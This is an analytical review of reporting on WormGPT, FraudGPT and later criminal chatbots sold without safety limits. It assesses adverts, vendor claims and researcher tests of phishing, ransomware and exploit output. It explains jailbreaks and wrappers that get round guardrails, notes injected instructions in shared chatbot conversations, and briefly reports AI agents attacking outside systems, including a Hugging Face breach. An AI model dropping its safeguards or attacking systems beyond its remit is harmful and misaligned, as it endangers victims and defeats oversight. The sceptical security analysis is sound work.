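# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on WormGPT, FraudGPT and later criminal chatbots

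## What Lakshmanan reported and where his claims came from

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist at The Hacker News, a computer security news site. Since July 2023 the site has covered chatbots that sellers offer to criminals as versions of ChatGPT without safety limits. It retold what security companies and Google had just published about these products and did not test them itself.

The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026) carries Lakshmanan's byline, but authorship of the early articles is less clear. The site's listings give a date and a subject category but no author for *WormGPT* (2023) and *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* (2023). A machine-translated repost, Kowatek's *New AI Tool Allows Cybercriminals to Launch Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* (2023), has the initials "THN" in place of a person's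 name. It is therefore safer to credit the outlet for the coverage of 2023 and January 2025.

### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes prose or code in answer to a request. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (formerly Bard) both run on LLMs. Their makers add guardrails, which are training and filters that make the chatbots refuse harmful requests. A malicious LLM is a chatbot that its seller markets to criminals as free of such limits, whatever model it runs on.

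The amount of work sellers put into that product varies widely. The easiest method is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its guardrails should make it refuse. Anyone can type one into an ordinary chatbot. A seller can also build a jailbreak into a wrapper, a product that passes its users' requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own. Wrappers usually send these requests through an API, a paid connection that lets software use the company's model. Researchers at Abnormal Security thought a tool named GhostGPT was probably a wrapper around either a jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-source model, according to SC Media's *GhostGPT offers AI coding, phishing assistance for cybercriminals*.

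Fine-tuning, which takes more effort, means training an existing model further on chosen material, which for a criminal product might be malware code. Customers can't easily tell a fine-tuned model from a jailbroken one, and sellers have reason not to disclose which they offer. SecurityWeek reported that the developers of WormGPT 4, a later product that reused the old name, would not say which method they had used.

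Business email compromise (BEC) is the crime that comes up most in the 2023 coverage. DomainTools' *161. The Early Bird Gets the WormGPT* (2023) describes it as a scam in which the criminal poses as a trusted figure, often someone inside the victim's organisation, and tricks the victim into sending money or confidential information. Clumsy English used to give many of these emails away, so a tool that writes fluent English seemed likely to help fraudsters a great deal.

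### WormGPT, July 2023

SlashNext, a security vendor that also publishes research on attacks, posted about WormGPT on 13 July 2023. The post survives in full as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a syndicated copy under Daniel Kelley's name. The Hacker News ran its article two days later. According to the article, sellers on underground forums were advertising a new tool for phishing and BEC that had no ethical limits and reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-source model from the group EleutherAI.

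Kelley is the main person quoted. Every sentence attributed to Kelley also appears in the SlashNext post, word for word apart from American spelling, so Kelley wrote the statements that the article introduces with "said". The article also cites the tool's seller and Check Point, an Israeli security company. Its main statements about WormGPT and its uses are sorted by origin below.

| Statement in the article | Whose claim it is | Counterpart in Kelley's post |
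|---|---|---|
| WormGPT is the "biggest enemy" of ChatGPT and good for illegal work | The seller | None in the running text; Kelley showed forum material as images |
| Forum advertisements offer it for phishing and BEC | SlashNext, describing the seller's pitch | Kelley: it "presents itself" as a criminal alternative to GPT models |
| It runs on GPT-J | Nobody named ("It's said to use") | Kelley states it as fact |
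| Criminals can automate convincing, personalised emails | Kelley | Same sentence, but about ChatGPT |
| AI gives emails good grammar and helps attackers with limited skills | Kelley | Same sentences, about generative AI in general |
| Tools like WormGPT could be "a powerful weapon" | The outlet | None |
| Novices can attack "swiftly and at scale" | The outlet | A weaker conclusion, tied to a test |
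| Criminals also promote jailbreaks for ChatGPT | The outlet | Close paraphrase, without credit |

The row about personalised emails doesn't show a small distortion in Lakshmanan's article. Kelley opened the SlashNext post with ChatGPT, described it as a model that generates human-like text, and then wrote that criminals can use "such technology" to automate fake emails. The post doesn't mention WormGPT until several paragraphs later. Lakshmanan's article puts Kelley's description of WormGPT first and the "such technology" sentence straight after it. The words are accurate, but a reader will naturally take them to describe what WormGPT can do.

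Kelley asked WormGPT for one email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and found the result persuasive and cunning. Kelley concluded that the "experiment underscores the significant threat posed by generative AI technologies like WormGPT", even when the user is a novice. Lakshmanan instead writes that WormGPT's lack of ethical boundaries "underscores the threat posed by generative AI", and that the tool lets novices launch attacks "swiftly and at scale" even if they lack the technical ability to do so.

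The shared phrasing makes the borrowing clear, but the article leaves out the experiment with the test email. It treats the absence of limits as evidence that attacks succeed, and it says so in the outlet's own voice without attributing the claim to a vendor. The article also adds claims about speed and scale. These have some basis in Kelley's post, which says that generative AI can automate email writing and that people with limited skills can use it, but the post gives no timings or email counts and reports no attack on anyone. A BEC attack also needs a target, a believable sender address and somewhere for the money to go, none of which a chatbot's prose supplies.

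Cyware's *New 'WormGPT' AI Tool Allows Cybercriminals to Launch Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2023), an entry in a security news digest dated 17 July, used that sentence as its entire summary of the article. Its readers therefore saw the article's least supported claim, with no mention of SlashNext or the single email.

Lakshmanan also left out Kelley's statements that the tool was "allegedly" trained on malware-related data and that its author kept the datasets confidential. Because of that secrecy, SlashNext could not check what, if anything, made WormGPT different from plain GPT-J. Lakshmanan didn't mention that SlashNext sells defences against BEC, or that it closed its post with an invitation to see a demonstration of them. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, but it is a reason to want to see the test.

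Lakshmanan also includes findings that weaken the article's alarming account of WormGPT. He quotes Check Point's finding that Bard had much weaker restrictions on cybersecurity requests than ChatGPT, which made it easier to get malicious content from Bard. He also cites Check Point's earlier report that criminals were using the API to get around ChatGPT's restrictions and trading stolen premium accounts. If so, criminals in July 2023 had alternatives to WormGPT, including mainstream products, but the article doesn't make that connection. It ends with an experiment by Mithril Security, whose researchers altered a copy of GPT-J to spread disinformation and uploaded it under a name resembling EleutherAI's. The experiment has little in common with WormGPT beyond the base model.

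The Hacker News handled some details better than others did. Kelley had written that GPT-J dates from 2021, but SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) gave 2021 as the year WormGPT itself was developed. Netenrich's *FraudGPT*, the vendor post behind The Hacker News's next article on the subject, gives WormGPT's launch date as 13 July 2023, the day SlashNext published its report, but SlashNext already had access to the tool by then. The Hacker News made neither mistake, and it was more cautious than Kelley about GPT-J, writing only that WormGPT was "said to use" it.

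### FraudGPT, July 2023

On 26 July, eleven days after the WormGPT article, The Hacker News reported on a second product, FraudGPT. Rakesh Krishnan, a researcher at the security vendor Netenrich, had found advertisements for it on Telegram channels and dark web marketplaces and had posted about it the day before. The article quoted Krishnan's description of a bot made exclusively for offensive work such as targeted phishing emails and payment card fraud. It also quoted the sales pitch of the seller, who used the alias CanadianKingpin, and repeated the subscription prices.

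The FraudGPT article identifies the seller's claims more clearly than the WormGPT article does. It attributes the promises of undetectable malware and the figure of more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews to the seller, whereas Netenrich had simply listed them among the product's features. The attribution matters because the tool had been circulating only since 22 July. Three thousand sales in a few days would be remarkable, and the number may include the seller's earlier sales of other hacking services.

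Krishnan's statements read as a researcher's findings, but Krishnan's post doesn't mention any test of FraudGPT. Krishnan judged from "the promoted content", meaning the seller's screenshots, that the tool could draft an email likely to make recipients click on a malicious link, and called FraudGPT a "potential" AI tool. A news article that quotes Krishnan on what FraudGPT is for is therefore repeating the seller's pitch under a researcher's name. Readers who know to discount CanadianKingpin's claims may not think to do so when the claims come from Krishnan.

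In another sentence, preserved in Vumetric's 2023 repost of the article, the outlet itself warns that such tools could act as a "launchpad for novice actors" who want to mount convincing phishing and BEC attacks at scale, leading to stolen data and unauthorised payments. This repeats the earlier claim about novices and scale, but only as a possibility. Krishnan was calmer about the danger. In the Netenrich post, he grants that rebuilding ChatGPT's technology without its safeguards isn't difficult, but points out that the attacks are still phishing, that conventional tools can still detect phishing written with AI, and that defenders can also catch what an attacker does next.

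### Google's report on state-backed hackers, January 2025

The article of 30 January 2025 drew on a different kind of evidence, a study by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of how hackers it already knew about had used Gemini. Google could do this because it runs the chatbot and can see what people ask it. The Hacker News reported that more than 57 distinct groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini. Google's main finding was that they were getting "productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". They mostly used it for research, fixing code, and writing or translating content.

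The article's examples support this. The Iranian group APT42 accounted for over 30 per cent of Gemini use by the country's hackers, and used it for phishing campaigns and research on defence experts. Chinese groups asked how to move through a victim's network after a break-in. Russian groups used Gemini to convert publicly available malware into another programming language. North Korean users drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, which fits the country's practice of placing IT workers in Western companies under false pretences. Google's researchers said many of those questions would be normal for any job applicant.

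The article devotes two sentences to criminal chatbots. Google had seen posts on underground forums advertising LLMs without safety limits, and the article names five: WormGPT, WolfGPT, EscapeGPT, FraudGPT and GhostGPT. It describes them as "explicitly designed" to write phishing emails, produce BEC templates and build fraudulent websites, but doesn't identify a seller, underlying model, user or victim for any of them. Four of the five names had appeared together a week earlier in a post by Abnormal Security (2025) announcing its discovery of GhostGPT. Google may have taken the names from that post or collected them itself. Either way, their presence in its report shows only that people advertised the tools, not that they worked. Google's records of Gemini use are not evidence about these other tools.

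The article quotes only Google. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers in a section headed "Jailbreak attempts: Basic and based on publicly available prompts". A seller who builds a wrapper around a mainstream model needs a jailbreak that works. If known hackers were trying prompts that anyone could look up, the sellers may have had little expertise to offer.

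The finding about productivity covers only Gemini, and mainly state-backed groups that Google could identify, though it has often been treated as a verdict on AI and hacking generally. It would not include someone who paid for FraudGPT unless that product was passing requests to Gemini. Arete reports that Google later found a tool called Xanthorox doing this. The finding was also soon out of date. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) announced that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations, including programs that change their behaviour while running. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, was slightly more cautious, writing that they were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

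### Later coverage

After January 2025, the site's AI stories focus more on how attackers use mainstream models. On 12 February 2026 it published *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026). SC Media's summary of the story, *Google Gemini weaponized in state-sponsored attacks*, describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to profile valuable targets and Chinese groups that used it to analyse vulnerabilities and debug exploit code. These are the same kinds of activity as in the 2025 report, but closer to the attack itself.

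The December 2025 *ThreatsDay Bulletin*, one of the site's round-ups, has 26 items, several of them on AI, but none names a criminal chatbot. One item describes attackers who planted malicious instructions in shared ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok conversations and then pushed those conversations up the search results. It includes a comment that an analyst at the security company Kroll gave directly to The Hacker News. Because the outlet does sometimes seek out its own sources, the lack of any original comment in the WormGPT article is more noticeable.

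The Hacker News' *Cybersecurity Recap* (2026) lists 19 lead stories from the site's weekly recaps from 13 July to 16 November 2026, and none is about a chatbot sold to criminals. Four are about AI models or agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that attacked outside systems or projects, including one on the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security evaluation. A fifth reports a US government warning that attackers were using AI to write exploit scripts against industrial controllers in water and energy plants.

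The trade in malicious LLMs had not stopped, and others besides Lakshmanan reported on it. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) covered a new service that the security company Trellix had found being offered to criminals, and Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* described another, called Luciferus.

The PhantomRaven article of 18 September 2026 does carry Lakshmanan's name. PhantomRaven is a program that steals credentials from software developers. Its operator hid it behind packages on npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code, and more than 100 malicious packages had turned up there by October 2025. Lakshmanan reported that the security company CrowdStrike had concluded, with high confidence, that its developer had probably used an LLM to write the program. CrowdStrike cited wordy comments, leftover placeholder code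 and statistical patterns in the code's text. It had not seen the stolen data for sale, and thought the operator was probably using break-ins to claim rewards from companies that pay for reports of security flaws.

This time The Hacker News explains the basis for CrowdStrike's judgement and keeps the word "likely" in the headline. The article doesn't name any LLM, criminal or mainstream. Near the end, Lakshmanan adds that the case shows attackers increasingly adopting LLMs, "compressing the time and effort" a campaign takes. CrowdStrike's quoted statements address who wrote the code and why, but not how long it took.

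## What forum advertisements and buyers' comments show

SlashNext and Netenrich found WormGPT and FraudGPT where criminals were advertising them, and The Hacker News reported their findings in July 2023. Most public evidence about malicious LLMs starts this way. Researchers read hacking forums and Telegram channels and record the prices, the claimed features, and which alias posted what and when.

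Hack Forums, an English-language forum, shows whether an account has used other names. The journalist Brian Krebs used this feature to trace WormGPT's seller, "Last", to an older nickname, then to a TikTok account with that nickname, and finally to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who agreed to an interview (Krebs on Security, 2023). Last had also posted screenshots of the customers' login page with the server's address blacked out, but Outpost24 recovered enough of the address to find the server, as Margarita Del Val describes in the company's *Dark AI tools*.

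Researchers can use forum posts to establish who sold a tool and when. They learn much less about how well it worked, because the seller writes the advertisement and chooses the screenshots.

### WormGPT, March to August 2023

Sources disagree about when WormGPT began, mostly because they count from different events. In *Hype vs. Reality*, their review for the security vendor Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini found a March post in which the seller announced that the tool was in development. Sales began three months later.

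| Date in 2023 | Event | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Work began, by the seller's own later account | Outpost24 |
| March | The seller announced the project on Hack Forums | Sancho and Ciancaglini |
| 28 June | Last put WormGPT on sale on Hack Forums | Outpost24 |
| 13 July | SlashNext published its post about the tool | SlashNext |
| 14 July | The seller, as "Laste", advertised on Exploit, a Russian-language forum | Outpost24 |
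| 8 August | Krebs published Morais's name; sales stopped | Krebs on Security; Sancho and Ciancaglini |
| 9 August | Last announced the end of the project | Outpost24 |

LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* dates WormGPT's start to March 2021, which matches none of these events. LevelBlue probably combined the month of the March announcement with the year of GPT-J, WormGPT's reported base model.

Last asked €100 for a month, €550 for a year and €5,000 for a private set-up, though EM360Tech reported a monthly price of €60. A second account, "darkstux", apparently the developer, charged $90 a month or $850 a year through a different Telegram channel. Last disowned all such channels and told customers that anyone selling outside the two official forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. Both channels then closed on the same day, which Outpost24 took as a sign that the two sellers were connected.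 Reported prices are therefore uncertain, because they may come from a reseller or an impostor.

Morais, the seller, told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid, but nobody has confirmed that number. If all of them had bought a full year at €550, revenue would have been €110,000, excluding any private set-ups.

The seller's description of the product changed with the audience. On Hack Forums, Last insisted that WormGPT was a fully customised system, not a jailbreak prompt for ChatGPT. Morais told Krebs that anyone who tested it would see no difference from other uncensored AI "or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from the size of its dataset. In the closing announcement, the seller wrote that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better. By then the seller had less reason to exaggerate, with nothing left to sell,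 but also had good reason to play the product down, having just been named by a journalist.

The same thing happened with the promise that WormGPT had no limits. By early August, Morais was saying that it blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime and usually returned incomplete BEC emails. Weeks earlier, SlashNext had obtained the fraudulent invoice email that made the tool famous. Yet in late July, Last was still assuring a forum user that malware from WormGPT was "99% sure" to get past most antivirus programs.

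Last blamed media attention for WormGPT's closure. Outpost24 notes that the announcement came after Krebs revealed Last's identity. WormGPT had been on sale for six weeks, and some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences.

### FraudGPT and its 3,000 sales

CanadianKingpin, FraudGPT's seller, opened a Telegram channel on 23 June 2023 and was advertising the tool by 22 July. Netenrich recorded prices from $200 a month to $1,700 a year. The channel already advertised other hacking and card fraud services, and FraudGPT's listed features would suit the same customers. Those features included finding "cardable" sites, where stolen cards work, and "non-VBV bins", ranges of card numbers that skip one of the bank's extra checks.

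Outpost24 traced the seller's claim of more than 3,000 sales to a probable source, a post announcing a return from holiday. In it, the seller claimed "over 3,000+ confirmed sales" in total on dark web markets since 2019, years before FraudGPT existed. Sancho and Ciancaglini found the figure in the Telegram adverts as a claim of 3,000 successful users of the AI services. Nobody has verified either claim, and neither is reliable evidence of how many people bought FraudGPT.

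LevelBlue found FraudGPT advertised under the same nickname on different boards, at prices from $90 to $200 a month. It could not tell whether the boards' rules, greed or an imitator explained the difference. The seller wrote, "I am not involved in the creation or development of this bot", and offered only to connect buyers to the source.

Within a week the same channel was offering DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT as well. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it very unlikely that these were four new models, since WormGPT's team had needed months to customise one. They found no proof that any of them worked, only promotional material and demonstration videos. The seller began deleting the adverts and videos on 3 August. SecurityWeek (2024) reported that Trend Micro still counted FraudGPT among the services that were "high on claims but low on proof".

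John Bambenek, Netenrich's principal threat hunter, said in SC Media's *New AI phishing tool FraudGPT tied to same group behind WormGPT* that the company knew of no active attacks using FraudGPT. He thought one actor was probably behind both FraudGPT and WormGPT. Outpost24 found no direct link, only a Telegram profile that combined CanadianKingpin's name with Laste's picture, which it attributed to a sloppy scammer. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SC Media that FraudGPT looked like "a lot of hot air to scam script kiddies out of cash". Script kiddies, novices who rely on tools that other people wrote, make good targets because someone who can't write malware can't easily judge a tool advertised as writing it.

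### What forum users thought

One WormGPT buyer complained that it was "not worth any dime", according to EM360Tech. The security vendor Sophos collected many more reactions in *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023. Its researchers read AI discussions on the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS and the English-language Breach Forums and Hack Forums. They found ten tools, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, and saw users call several of them scams.

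These comments need as much care as the adverts, because someone who calls a tool a scam may be a rival or may never have paid for it. The more useful comments describe the user's own experience. A Hack Forums member reported that a WormGPT licence had stopped working. Another user couldn't get the demo of XXXGPT to write malware, though its seller promoted the tool at $90 a month as having "no censorship or restrictions". Evil-GPT, which cost $10, was better received. One reviewer thought it inaccurate on hacking questions but possibly worth the money to play around with.

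Sophos also found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the forums, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Users on all four forums doubted that LLMs were much help with crime. Some called ChatGPT overrated or useless for malware, and others worried that antivirus programs would catch AI-written code or that the police could read their queries. A chatbot that the administrator of XSS launched for members ran on an OpenAI model and refused to help them write malware.

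The researchers saw a few examples of AI-written malware, none of it novel or sophisticated, and little sign of anyone admitting to using AI in a real attack. They warned that four forums can't represent all criminals. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the alarm of that summer, because criminals on these forums were the obvious customers for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and many of them were unimpressed.

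A year later, little had changed. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only three new tools of this kind, one of them with a download link that didn't work. A forum user said another was no different from normal ChatGPT. A few criminals had started using AI for spam and for sifting through data. Sophos counted fewer than 150 posts about LLMs in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum.

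### The market in 2026

By 2026, AI was an increasingly prominent topic among criminals, according to Sophos' Counter Threat Unit in *AI in the underground*. The unit gave no post counts, so the change can't be measured against Sophos' earlier studies. Forum users were sharing jailbreaks and setup advice, and since January more of them had been advertising for specialists who could use AI for them.

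Some people who write malware by hand feared losing work to AI. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) mentions one who also expected the products to get worse. Some forum members remained sceptical. When Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April because of its skill at finding software flaws, they thought company executives were overreacting.

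Sophos also noticed that "AI" had become a selling point. One seller advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool, that connected to Claude. The researchers thought such features mainly made existing work more convenient. A forum administrator described a program for disguising malware, supposedly improved with AI, in almost the same words that someone else had posted on X the day before. Sophos did not verify the claimed capabilities of any of these products.

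The same doubts apply to MessiahGPT, which Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes. Its operator advertised it on BreachForums from $8 a month, with 50 free queries and no registration. The operator claimed to have trained the model from scratch with no ethical constraints, and promised complete ransomware, phishing kits and instructions for explosives. A comparison table in the advert showed MessiahGPT answering requests that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large refused.

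Trellix confirmed that the service was online and said its technical claims couldn't be verified from outside. It reported no test of the service, although anyone could have sent 50 queries for free. Those queries could have shown whether the model wrote ransomware, though not how the operator had trained it. Trellix still concluded that the services it found are "in active use" among criminals, based mostly on adverts and the replies under them.

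Sophos also examined Luciferus, which a seller called "Optimus_Prime" advertised on Exploit on 24 August 2026. According to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, the forum prices were $35, $55 and $75 a month for the Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness tiers. The product's website used different tier names and listed prices from $22 to about $47.

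Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and got source code and an explanation in Russian. The test showed that Luciferus accepts such requests, but the researchers didn't run the code to see whether it worked. They also couldn't verify the seller's claim of a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Alibaba's open-source Qwen.

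The best-known figure for the growth of the whole trade comes from Halcyon, a company that specialises in ransomware. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported on a talk given on 2 June by Cynthia Kaiser, who leads Halcyon's ransomware research. Her team analysed 4,000 entries and covered 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets. Posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,800 per cent.

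The percentage is so large partly because the starting number, 38, was very small, and it covers only two months. It also measures posts rather than sales. Kaiser described sellers who distribute their products automatically through Telegram bots and advertise the same thing in several places, so a few busy sellers could account for many posts. Most of the offers Halcyon found were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, with stolen ChatGPT accounts priced from 10 cents. Much of the growth may therefore be in access to ordinary chatbots.

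Flashpoint, another company that monitors criminal forums, counted over 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026. That is an average of more than 3.6 million a month, about 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February. The two companies were clearly counting different things, and neither total measures how many criminals use AI.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) looked more closely at a smaller sample, analysing more than 160 forum conversations collected over seven months. Many of the products were wrappers around mainstream models, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Users complained of short-lived services and poor quality, and some feared that sellers were recording what they typed. Rapid7 also found many of the products short-lived or deceptive, but thought the demand for them was real.

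### How far the adverts can be trusted

Like SlashNext, the other companies that publicise these tools sell protection against them. Trellix recommends its own AI product at the end of its post, and Outpost24 advertises a service that monitors the dark web. Selling protection gives these companies a reason to pick out the most alarming adverts. But Sophos and Trend Micro sell security products too, and in 2023 they published the most sceptical accounts.

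An advert is good evidence that somebody offered a product on a certain date at a certain price. Taken together, adverts also show what sellers think buyers want. From WormGPT to Luciferus, sellers have offered a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests and, very often, promised privacy. Dupont suggested to Help Net Security that defenders could get an early warning of wider adoption by tracking how often AI claims appear in underground sales listings.

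Prices are harder to interpret. WormGPT cost €100 a month in 2023 and MessiahGPT $8 in 2026. Cheaper models could explain the difference, but so could a seller who doesn't intend to deliver much.

Adverts can't establish that a tool works or that it sold. Someone has to use it and test its output to show that it works. No payment records accompany the figures of 200 customers for Morais and 3,000 sales for CanadianKingpin. Sophos wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how much WormGPT had helped in any real attack.

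Sophos acknowledged in 2026 that some criminals may be trying out AI without discussing it on forums. A fraudster with a method that works has little reason to tell competitors, so the low post counts of 2023 don't prove that few criminals were using AI.

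## What the tools produced when researchers tried them

Testing a malicious LLM usually means paying a criminal for access, which helps explain why few researchers have done it. The security company Trustwave refused to pay, writing that "we will not enrich a bad guy by buying the service", and admitted that it wasn't certain how well WormGPT and FraudGPT worked. In *Malla*, an academic study of criminal AI services, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) report paying for both tools and receiving nothing. Forum users reported similar experiences with WormGPT. The researchers also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The last payment arrived on 12 September 2023, a month after the seller had announced the project's end.

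Some researchers got access to the tools. SlashNext obtained one email from WormGPT, and Abnormal Security's *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025) shows one from GhostGPT. Lin's team obtained nine other services. Forescout, a security company, compared underground tools with mainstream models in early 2025, and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published its trials of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT that November.

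| Trial | Requests and attempts | How the researchers judged the output | Mainstream comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashNext: WormGPT | One email shown; attempts not stated | Own opinion | None |
| Lin and colleagues: nine services | 31 requests, three times each | Automatic checks, a test system and 83 participants | None scored |
| Abnormal Security: GhostGPT | One email shown; attempts not stated | Own opinion | None |
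| Forescout: 11 underground tools | Four tasks, up to five attempts each | Whether the tool found the flaw or wrote a working exploit | 17 commercial models |
| Unit 42: WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT | Six outputs described; attempts not stated | Own description | None |

A fluent email is the easiest of these results to get. Code is harder because it has to run and do what the user wanted. A completed attack also needs a victim and a way into their systems, and no trial in the table included a real victim.

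### Phishing emails from WormGPT and GhostGPT

SlashNext's post on Security Boulevard mentions "tests" of WormGPT but describes only the invoice email, which nobody outside the team evaluated. Kelley described WormGPT as similar to ChatGPT but without the ethical limits. He didn't ask ChatGPT for the same email, so readers can't tell whether WormGPT's was better than ChatGPT's would have been or whether WormGPT was only less likely to refuse.

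Abnormal Security's trial of GhostGPT eighteen months later was much the same. GhostGPT ran as a Telegram bot that buyers could use as soon as they paid. Abnormal Security called it "relatively affordable" but gave no price. The seller promised not to keep logs, but buyers had no way to check. The researchers suspected that GhostGPT might be a wrapper around another company's model, in which case that company could have kept records even if the seller kept none.

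Abnormal Security's researchers asked GhostGPT for an email posing as a message from DocuSign, the electronic signature service, and got a template they found convincing. They wrote that it demonstrated an ability to trick potential victims, but reported no test on recipients. Their post also lists malware and exploit code among GhostGPT's uses, based on its marketing, but they described no attempt to produce either.

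Lin and colleagues showed 83 participants a mixture of genuine emails, phishing emails from the criminal AI services, and phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the AI-written phishing emails, against 69 per cent of the older ones. The AI emails had good grammar, but they mostly made urgent demands for account details or money, which people have learned to distrust. The older ones more often invited the reader to open a document or get in touch.

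The result is limited because the survey hid sender addresses, which people normally use to spot a fake, and the services dated from 2023. Newer models may well write more persuasive emails. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a researcher's admiration for an email's prose as a measure of how many people it would fool.

### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Advertisements for WormGPT 4 appeared around 27 September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and buyers could also get the source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Lifetime access to such tools may not last long. Earlier that year, Forescout found seven apparently abandoned Telegram bots, some of which had offered lifetime access for up to $300.

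Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock every PDF file on a Windows computer. The tool returned a short script that used strong, standard encryption and had an option to send stolen data to the attacker. It also wrote a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled.

KawaiiGPT is a free tool that Unit 42 says appeared in July 2025. Unit 42 set it up in less than five minutes on most Linux systems. It produced a phishing email that claimed to be from a bank, a ransom note with payment instructions, a script for moving from one computer on a network to another, and a script for finding saved emails and sending them out.

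Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4's ransomware script "functional" in one place and "rudimentary" in another. Its post doesn't describe running the script or testing it against antivirus software. The trial therefore shows that WormGPT 4 will write basic ransomware code on request, which a mainstream chatbot should refuse to do. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a customer used the code on a company.

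The KawaiiGPT outputs left plenty of work for the attacker. The link in the bank email pointed to an address containing the word "fake", so a criminal would have needed a more plausible address and a website behind it. The script for moving through a network logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a foothold and a working login. Unit 42 concedes that this script offers nothing very new, and that the email-stealing script is simple, although someone with limited programming experience could extend it. It then argues that the ransom note lets novices run a complete ransomware operation and concentrate "solely on breaching the target system", but that breach is a large part of the work.

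Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, was more measured in interviews. CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* reports that internal tests at Palo Alto Networks found most LLM-generated malware easy to detect. Piazza told Information Security Media Group's *Hacking as a Prompt* that such code draws on known samples that security products often recognise, while people can find new ways to hide an attack. The Unit 42 post, by contrast, calls KawaiiGPT's email-stealing script "stealthy and effective" because it relies on a common, legitimate software component. The internal tests are stronger evidence than the post's argument about that component.

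Unit 42 couldn't establish how WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT was built. WormGPT 4's developers kept their method secret, and jailbreaking could explain the tool's behaviour as well as fine-tuning could. Unit 42's post still calls both products "purpose-built" and describes the new WormGPT as an evolution beyond simple jailbroken models. Its only evidence for that distinction was how the sellers presented their products. KawaiiGPT's promoters said it was a custom model, which Unit 42 neither confirmed nor rejected. CyberScoop thought KawaiiGPT was probably a copy of an open-source or older commercial model, and an update from the tool's creator mentioned xAI's chatbot Grok and Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

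The evidence about users is also thin. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed more than 500 registered users, and its Telegram channel had 180 members. CyberScoop misreported the registered users as a community of "around 500 developers" who maintain the tool. Unit 42 concluded that its analysis "confirms" that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs, but it didn't connect either product to a victim.

### Whether the code worked

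Lin and colleagues went further than Unit 42 in checking code. They took their requests from the sellers' advertisements, which should have favoured the tools. Even so, the share of responses with code that compiled (could be turned into a program without errors) ranged from 5 per cent for XXXGPT to 67 per cent for EscapeGPT. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

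VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, detected none of EscapeGPT's compilable code. Security professionals then examined 30 code samples that had compiled and escaped detection, taken from various tools. They found that 26 had malicious functions, such as deleting files or stealing browser data. These results seem to conflict with Piazza's view that security products usually catch such code, though passing a file scan is easier than running unnoticed on a protected computer.

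The services could reproduce textbook techniques but couldn't adapt them to the particular software they were asked to attack. Lin's team asked for programs that would exploit two publicly known flaws in the software VICIdial. The services wrote 50 of these exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked on the test system. Many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. Seven exploits from the wider test did work against WebGoat, a training program that its makers leave vulnerable on purpose.

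Between February and April 2025, Forescout researchers compared underground tools directly with mainstream models on four tasks. Two required finding a flaw in a short program, and two required writing an exploit. The researchers collected 23 underground tools but could fully test only 11. About half the underground tools and about half the commercial ones managed the easier exploit. Only three models, all mainstream, managed the harder one: DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

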